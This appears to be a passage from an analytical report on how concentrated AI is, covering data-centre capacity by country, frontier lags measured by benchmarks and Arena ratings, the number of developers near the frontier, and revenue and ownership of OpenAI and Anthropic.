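Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre on the Abu Dhabi campus, is a good example of how much the definition matters. G42, an Emirati company, is building the campus and will run it with several American companies. Epoch AI's database lists the data centre's country as the United Arab Emirates, its owner as OpenAI's Stargate project and its user as OpenAI. It would be counted as Emirati by location and American by owner, and a count of operating sites would have left it out in 2025. At an estimated 2.5 million H100-equivalents, it would have more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

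None of these shares measures who uses the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster database, warns that location does not show this, because many customers rent computing power remotely. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can generally rent chips outside China under current US rules, and its smuggling estimates exclude that use. American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread, Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. An American data centre can therefore extend a Chinese developer's reach.

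### Notable models

The usual count of models by country comes from the AI Index, a yearly Stanford University report that relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models. Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, and a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so an international project can count for more than one country.

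Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The world total was 50 in 2020, 78 in 2021, 91 in 2022, 119 in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Stanford HAI gives exact country figures only for 2025 but reports that releases fell in every major region that year, so the United States must have had more than 50 in 2024 and China more than 30. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so figures for the same year differ between editions of the report.

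Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models in 2025, or 91.6%, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Alibaba produced more than a third of China's models, and OpenAI and Google together produced about three-fifths of the American ones.

Europe's share is much smaller when the count is limited to notable models or weighted by training compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a cumulative AI Index count of all models, notable or not, with 1,618 from the United States, 849 from China and 666 from Europe and Central Asia. Europe has two entries on the list of notable models for 2025. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* weights notable models by training compute and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. This weighting relies on estimates because several leading American developers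 no longer publish training details.

Model counts are also a poor measure of quality, because a country with one excellent model ranks below a country with five models that are a year behind.

### Operating and announced capacity

Many other governments want data centres of their own, and the announcements are far larger than anything they have running.

| Place | Announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
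| Europe | 21 GW by 2031 | About 2 GW by the end of 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | Work started on the first gigawatt in 2025 |
| India | 5 GW | One 100 MW site in Mumbai took six years to open |
| South Korea | 4 GW | No major operating site known in June 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | First 300 MW at the new city of Neom due in 2028 |
| Japan | Sites of several hundred MW | Marginal share of known clusters in May 2025 |

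Europe 2031 compiled most of the announced figures, and its European total assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. Even then, Europe's share of world compute would rise from roughly 5% today to 8% in 2028, then fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031, because its capacity would grow about tenfold but so would everyone else's.

The European Union's main programme, the AI Gigafactories, would support large computing centres across the bloc. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later construction had not begun anywhere, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them on more than 200 megawatts.

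Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and concluded that speed matters more than cheap electricity or tax breaks. In the United States, a year's delay would cost the owner about $550 million, while doubling electricity prices would cost $441 million. A typical project takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If they are right, a government can attract more data centres by speeding up permits and grid connections than by paying subsidies. But their model depends on many contestable assumptions, and they trust its general patterns more than its exact figures.

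The Emirates came first in that ranking, but the calculation left out the war between the United States and Iran. Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and building costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of data centre capacity over five years and is starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips.

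China's own programme, "East Data, West Compute", is older and larger. It aimed to raise national capacity to 300 billion billion operations per second in 2025, according to Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*. The target is measured in 32-bit operations and includes general computing, so it cannot be compared directly with a count of H100-equivalents.

South Korea shows that a country can develop models without much compute at home. It came third in notable models in 2025, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI data centre operating there.

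### National shares and government power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries hosting data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Europe 2031 adds that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a large share of the world's compute. Both arguments depend on governments being able to use machines that mostly belong to private companies.

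Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries are linked to each, through either a company's headquarters or production on their soil. Switzerland has nine links through headquarters but only one through production, while Vietnam has one through headquarters and four through production. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control.

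The country that hosts a data centre can refuse permits, ration electricity or send in the police, and the country where the owner has its headquarters can regulate or sanction the company. A government can also have power over chips that are neither on its territory nor owned by its companies, as the United States does through export controls. Stargate UAE depends on Emirati land and electricity, an American owner, and US permission to ship the chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes US export controls in December 2026 as at a crossroads between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, so their effect depends on political decisions as well as on the number of chips.

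Dependence on foreign suppliers limits a country's power. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, but the American lead also depends on Taiwan's chip plants. Finding out how much compute a government could take over in a crisis would require studying emergency laws and the contracts between data centre owners and their customers.

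## How many developers are near the frontier

Analysts use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to see how many developers can turn chips and data centres into a leading model. Only three companies held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between March 2023 and August 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group just behind them is larger and less stable. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai traded the lead among Chinese developers from January 2025 to July 2026, according to Epoch AI's scores.

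### From test scores to months

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The ECI avoids this problem by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the approach, which resembles how examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

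score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, it should score 59% and 72%.

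Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify.

Epoch AI converts the Chinese models' gap from points to months with the same kind of day-by-day comparison it uses for open-weight models, except that a Chinese model counts as matching an American leader if it comes within one point. Epoch AI measures the lag from the release of the newest American leader that the Chinese model matches.

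DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a model's measured lag depends on which release it is counted from. R1 came out on 20 January 2025 with a score of 139.7, above OpenAI's 130-day-old o1-mini (136.6) but below its 34-day-old o1 (142.7). Epoch AI's rule counts from o1-mini, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. Counting from o1's release, when the frontier passed R1's score, gives about one month. Both are defensible because the frontier moves in jumps and R1's score fell between two levels.

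### Lags by country and by openness

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, although Epoch AI credits Google DeepMind's models partly to Britain. Through the end of 2025, Chinese models' lag was longest in May 2024, when one of them first matched GPT-4. Epoch AI published an average lag for open-weight models in October 2025 and another in May 2026.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag |
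|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The Chinese lag is longer than the open-weight lag even though most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. For 2026, much of the difference comes from Epoch AI's allowance for statistical error. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as matching an older leader if it ranks higher in at least 5% of refits on resampled scores, which makes the open-weight lag shorter.

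Another problem is that developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public, or inadvertently train it on those questions. A comparison across 17 benchmarks suggests this matters a good deal. It sets several threshold scores on each benchmark and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each one. In 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

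The private figure could be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark. But Epoch AI accepts that open-weight developers may optimise harder for benchmarks and that its estimates of the lag may therefore be too short.

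The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The ECI estimate for the same model is similar, at 8.5 months. Moonshot had released a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, four days earlier, and its lag was 6.4 months. Testing DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, therefore does not always show how far China's best model trails.

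Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight model of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 did better on short, narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks. Open-weight models may have been catching up in this field. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for the next model, GLM-5.3, does not show that they stopped, because the two organisations use different tests.

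### Why user votes show a closer race

Stanford HAI's AI Index describes a much tighter contest. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and six developers shared the top tier. These figures come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its ratings work like those in chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, it should win

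share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the leading Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a gap of 39 points, voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% lead is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same votes would produce a lead of 8.4%.

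Other percentages are just as hard to compare. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell to 6% that month. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%. A fall within one series is evidence that China is catching up, but the level cannot be compared with Arena's 2.7% or converted into months.

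The "top tier" is also loosely defined. It consists of Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which scored 1,424 points. ByteDance's model and Z.ai's GLM-5 (1,454) both rated higher than DeepSeek's, so the same cut-off should include at least eight developers. France's Mistral was eight points below DeepSeek.

Arena and the ECI disagree mainly because they use different questions. Several models can give good answers to most of what people ask, so Arena votes often depend on tone, layout or length. The ECI depends more on hard benchmarks, where weaker models fail. The clearest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which The Decoder reports came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close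 to 90%.

Arena ratings may also reflect how well developers have adapted their models to Arena. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who found that developers could test model variants privately and that extra Arena data improved results on tests derived from Arena.

Observers disagreed about Kimi K3 in the same way. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited its Arena results and a price 40% below Claude Opus 4.8's. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. scaling01 attributed the short lag on the Artificial Analysis index to the index's weighting, which gives 58% to agents and short coding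 problems.

For assessing concentration, Arena is better evidence of whether an ordinary user could switch to a rival without noticing much, while the ECI is better for judging which developers' models can do the hardest work.

### Counting the developers

Here, a developer counts as within three months of the frontier if its best model would have been within one ECI point of the world's best model three months earlier. The same rule applies at six and twelve months. It measures a developer's lag from when the world's best model moved more than one point ahead of the developer's current best, so followers appear closer to the frontier than they do under Epoch AI's method.

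| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| End of 2023 | 1 | 1 | About 8 |
| End of 2025 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 August 2026 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 November 2026 | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 10 |

The ECI starts in 2023, so the row for 2020 is based on the judgement that no other developer had released a language model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 by the end of that year. In 2023 OpenAI was alone again, because no other developer had matched GPT-4. The twelve-month figure for 2023 assumes that the model behind the original ChatGPT would have scored about 113, as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did.

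By the end of 2025, Google and Anthropic were within three months of OpenAI, and xAI was within six. DeepSeek and Moonshot were about six months and three weeks behind OpenAI, and Alibaba and Z.ai were within a year. CAISI had already described growing depth in China's AI sector that November.

In August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of everyone else. Moonshot, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and Meta were within six months of the frontier, and xAI, Z.ai, MiniMax and the American start-up Thinking Machines were within twelve. Six of these eleven developers were American and five were Chinese. Google, which owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, ranked fifth, behind two Chinese developers, although the margins of error overlap. Mistral, the leading European developer, was 16 months behind.

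Google, DeepSeek and Meta were within six months of the frontier by only a few days. Without them, the six-month count would have stayed at four instead of rising to seven. That rise is therefore weaker evidence of a widening field than the rise from eight to eleven in the number of developers within a year of the frontier.

The counts in the November row are minimums, unless Epoch AI revised the older scores. A developer that releases nothing falls one month further behind each month, so the maximum lag for each developer in November can be calculated from the August scores. New releases could only raise the counts.

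Training compute gives a very different list. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Twelve developers had made them:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection, Z.ai | 2 each |
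| Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco | 1 each |

When developers disclose little about a model, Epoch AI infers its compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

Even a perfect list of developers by training compute would be a poor guide to who is near the frontier. The list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco but omits DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's strongest developers. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold, yet R1 came closer to the frontier than most models on the list did.

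### From open to closed

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that scored one ECI point below the best closed model of the time. Its successor, Llama 4, disappointed, and by the end of 2025 Meta was more than 15 months behind the frontier. Meta rejoined the leading group in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which scored 152.6 on the ECI, but this model was closed, so outsiders could not download it as they could Llama.

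Some Chinese developers have also kept strong models closed. Alibaba offers many open-weight models, but it released Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own services. Qwen 3.6 Plus was the highest-scoring Chinese model for a week in spring 2026. Kimi K3, by contrast, has open weights and scored 157.3, about five points below the frontier.

The number of developers near the frontier can rise while the number of organisations that can run a near-frontier model on their own machines stays the same. The second number can also rise without the first, because one open-weight release lets thousands of companies adapt a strong model that none of them could have trained.

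### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags and counts depend on released models, and this is their most serious limit. If a leader keeps a model to itself for some months before release, the real lag is

real lag = measured lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, six weeks before selected partners did. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. The best public model in late February scored 156.2, and no public model reached 161 until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If the February version was as good as the later one, Anthropic's staff had a model of this level two months before the public did.

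Developers hold models back for safety or commercial reasons, and in 2026 also because of government limits on releases. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. Its public relative, Claude Fable 5, was hard to score because its safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Testers therefore had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 itself or the product that customers receive.

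Later releases suggest that the hidden lead could be large. In July 2026 scaling01 presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished training stronger models. By November the best ECI score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, up from 162.5 in early August. The usual trend would have added about four points in that time, and revisions to the index account for perhaps two more. The rest could mean that the leaders held models back over the summer, but a successful new training run would also explain it.

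Followers may hold models back too, which would cancel part of the effect. But a developer that is behind has more reason to publish its best work quickly, to win customers and attention. The real gap is therefore probably wider than the public one, though only the companies know by how much.

### What a lag of fixed length is worth

Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI almost doubled in speed in April 2024, so a seven-month lag now means a larger gap in points. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by six points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points. At the later pace of 14 points a year, the same lag equals about eight points.

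By Epoch AI's rough estimate when it launched the index, models that scored five points higher could complete tasks twice as long, measured by how long the tasks take a person. On that basis, a leader seven months ahead could once handle tasks 1.6 times as long as the follower's, and can now handle tasks about three times as long. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, which he says is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now".

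The larger jump matters less to someone with a fixed job than to someone facing a competitor. On Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind. A company that needs 80% on a task like this has to wait about seven months for an open-weight model, however far the frontier moves in the meantime.

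The lag is the time defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. With a lag of six or seven months, software makers must now prepare for a much larger jump in what attackers can do than they would have in the same time in 2023.

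## Who earns the money: company accounts and share prices

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers furthest ahead in August 2026, also received more than half of what customers paid for generative AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion by August 2026. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the run rate of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion in June 2026 and later at nearly $200 billion. Those estimates put the two companies' share between 53% and 60%.

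Their squared market shares add up to 1,456 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) using the larger estimate of the market's size and 1,902 using the smaller one, not counting other companies. The market may therefore be above or below the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration.

The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a much higher share because it compares the two companies only with other start-ups, leaving out Google, Microsoft and every other established company that sells AI.

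| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Anthropic's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | about $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 62% |

You and Bye link the acceleration in 2026 to the spread of coding agents. They note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

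Growth slowed in the autumn. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, only 12% above the August total, though Anthropic may have grown since September.

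Payment records also point to a slowdown. Ramp provides company cards and payment software to American businesses. Its customers' AI spending rose by 1.65% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). At that pace, spending would grow by about 22% a year.

### Gross and net revenue

Comparisons of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue depend partly on how each company counts sales through cloud providers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer paying a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. If the service is Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. The Decoder reports that this share is 20% when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud, so a $100 sale adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue.

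US accounting rules allow a company to report either the full price of a sale or only its own share, depending on whether it controls the sale to the customer or supplies another company's sale. Anthropic regards itself as the seller, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the seller on Azure.

The right correction depends on what is being compared. To compare customer spending on each developer's models, an analyst would count every sale in full, which would add $80 to OpenAI's total for every $20 it now records from Azure. To compare how much each developer keeps, the analyst would subtract the cloud providers' fees from Anthropic's total and the payments to Microsoft from OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and does not deduct this from the revenue figure it publishes.

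A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that subtracting the fees it pays to sales partners would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%. The company's filings suggest a larger reduction. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in those six months was about $16.4 billion, so the fees came to at least 16% of it. Taking 16% off the August run rate leaves Anthropic with about $55 billion, still well ahead of OpenAI's $40 billion, so the accounting difference explains only part of Anthropic's lead.

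A fast-growing company's run rate also exceeds the revenue in its accounts. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, equivalent to $40 billion a year. Its run rate at the end of that quarter was already about $50 billion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI multiplies its last four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic does much the same but multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12. A good month therefore raises the run rate far more than it raises the year's actual sales.

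### What Chinese developers earn

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. At the August run rate, that would be around $10 billion a year. The money comes from consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licensing, and extra sales of cloud services and advertising. These extra sales are hard to measure because a company such as Alibaba can give a model away and earn the money back when customers run it in Alibaba's cloud.

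This revenue gap is far larger than the capability gap of several months, partly because of price competition. DeepSeek set off a price war in 2024 that cut the price of using models through programming interfaces by 92%, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave investors their first detailed accounts of Chinese model developers. Both companies lost more than $10 for every dollar of revenue. Zhipu made 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, and MiniMax made 71% from consumer apps.

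Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese customers pay little for text models and general assistants, though they do pay for video generation. Chinese developers therefore increasingly depend on foreign customers. DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model.

Revenue is a poor measure of how far Chinese models have spread, because a foreign company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and depend heavily on it without paying the developer. Chinese developers can therefore have influence despite low revenue, but low revenue limits how many chips they can buy without help from a parent company, investors or the state.

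### Business customers

The most widely quoted shares of business spending come from Menlo Ventures, an American venture capital firm. Willison (2024) quotes its estimates for 2023 and 2024. Its *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gives the mid-2025 figures, and *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning* gives those for the end of 2025.

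| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 62% | 2,644 |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | 58% | 1,732 |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 57% | 1,649 |
| End of 2025 | 27% | 40% | 67% | 2,329 |

Most of the market stayed with a few companies, even though OpenAI lost almost half of its share in two years and Anthropic more than tripled its own. In mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together held 77%, of which Google had 20%. Meta's Llama models had 9% and DeepSeek 1%. Those five shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,131, above the threshold for high concentration. OpenAI and Anthropic together held 62% in 2023 and 67% at the end of 2025, so the top three held at least that much.

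Anthropic's rise shows that a leader's customers can leave. A business that reaches models through a programming interface can switch developers with little work. But most switching was between closed developers. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) concluded in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that spending was consolidating around a few closed models.

Menlo has a conflict of interest because it had invested in Anthropic in several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025) and gains if customers and other investors believe that Anthropic is winning. Its survey, by Tully and colleagues, was also small, covering just over 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies. If each had named one main supplier, the margin of error on Anthropic's seven-point lead over OpenAI would have been about 12 points, so the survey alone could not have established who was ahead in mid-2025. Summaries of Menlo's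 work also variously describe the shares as usage, adoption and spending, which can differ greatly when a few companies spend heavily.

A survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, instead put OpenAI ahead, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. It found that 78% of chief information officers used OpenAI's models in production, compared with 44% for Anthropic's. Menlo's survey included start-ups, some of which build coding tools and buy huge amounts of model output, while a16z surveyed executives at large companies. Both surveys found that Anthropic was gaining.

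Company accounts are better evidence, and by 2026 they supported Menlo's ranking. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, a little over half of it from businesses. Anthropic made about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months through cloud marketplaces, where the buyers are mostly companies. If that share held in the third quarter, marketplace sales brought in $7.5 billion, not counting businesses that bought directly from Anthropic. OpenAI's figure leaves out most of the value of its Azure sales, so the gap in customer spending could be smaller.

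The size of the market is less certain than the ranking of its leaders. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found that four widely cited figures for business AI revenue in 2025 differed by a factor of 40. Menlo Ventures' figure was $37 billion for the United States, while the run rates that sellers disclosed totaled $100–135 billion worldwide. Estimates differ in whether they include chips, cloud services, consulting and ordinary software with an AI feature. Menlo's *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total.

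### Where the revenue goes

Much of the revenue an AI developer collects can go to its suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost three-fifths of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The quarter's costs also included $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations.

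OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was far larger, at $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). High revenue has therefore not yet produced the steady profits that economists associate with monopoly. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that customers had real alternatives.

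Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend much more than they earn. Anthropic had about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, puts OpenAI's compute commitments up to the end of the decade at about $750 billion. That equals 15 years of revenue at its November run rate. Neither company can pay these sums from sales alone unless its revenue grows several times over.

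The suppliers have a safer claim on the money than the developers do. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, however much capacity it uses. If AI demand is lower than expected, Anthropic bears the first loss, and the loss reaches the cloud companies if Anthropic cannot pay.

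### Suppliers, rivals and shareholders

Amazon and Google also own much of Anthropic. They held 14.6% and 13.4% when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83 per share, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion. The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion for them, including $10 billion that Google invested in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares in that sale, so Anthropic's shareholders include companies at nearly every stage of making and running AI chips.

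Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares while its stake is no more than 12%. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025.

Critics call such deals circular because a cloud company invests in a developer that then spends the money on its cloud. Amazon and Google's investments in Anthropic total $51 billion, which is 22% of the $231 billion that Anthropic has promised them, so most of the money must come from customers or other investors.

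Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent chips to it, sell its models to their own cloud customers for a fee, and compete with it. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that these partners can see its prices and contract terms, and that they may give scarce compute to their own projects or to competitors they have invested in. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said the stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

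The number of developers therefore overstates how independent they are. If Anthropic takes a customer from Google, Google loses the sale but still earns rent on the chips, a gain on its Anthropic shares, and a fee if the customer buys through Google's cloud. This may weaken Google's reason to compete hard, but it also gives Anthropic money and chips to challenge Google, which a developer without such a partner might not have found.

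### Who controls Anthropic

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock that separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9% in total |
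| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None unless the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together about an eighth of the company's stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Their single Class F share still gives them a majority on most questions, and they would keep that majority even after donating the 80% of their equity that each has pledged. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for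 90 days.

However, the trust, not the founders, chooses most of the directors. Its five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The strength of this check is disputed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would take charge only after enough founders had left.

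Public investors in Anthropic got very little control of the company. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, or about 8% of its stock, for about $94 billion, including an extra allotment for the banks (Anthropic, 2026). The company said in its first prospectus that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

A table of shareholders would thus misrepresent who holds power. It would show two hyperscalers owning more than a quarter of Anthropic, although neither can vote, and it would omit the majority held by seven people. It would also omit the hyperscalers' real influence, which comes from the chips and sales channels they control.

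### What a share price measures

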